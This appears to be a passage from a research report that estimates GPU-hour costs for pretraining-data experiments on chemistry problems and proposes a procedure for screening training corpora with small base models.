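The experiment on chemistry problems needs only modest compute at a small scale. With three doses and four seeds, it requires 12 pretraining runs. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 83 hours on one modern GPU running at 400 trillion operations per second, so the 12 runs would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Two recipes and one further stage add 48 short training runs of 200 million tokens each, which would take about 40 GPU-hours in total. Once the base models are trained, testing them after fine-tuning takes little additional compute, unless the tests involve very long written answers.

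Attribution does not necessarily take less compute. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 GPU-hours, including the forgetting experiments. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 on much smaller models, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports about 5,700 just to check its attributions by retraining.

The compute needed for the chemistry experiment rises quickly with model size. Pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters on seven times as many tokens would take about 49,000 GPU-hours. A developer of large models would therefore have to rely on small ones for most choices, even though Fan and colleagues found a reversal between 240 million and 1 billion parameters. Running the experiment at two small sizes would at least show whether the effect is already changing with scale.

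For routine choices, a developer can discard corpora whose base models score clearly worse on tests known to predict results after fine-tuning, and fine-tune only the models whose scores are within the margin of error. A short standard run such as Tiny-SFT is probably enough for most of these comparisons. Corpora meant to influence later training, such as worked solutions, safety text and documents about how a model should behave, should skip the initial screening, because a low base score is a weak reason to reject them.
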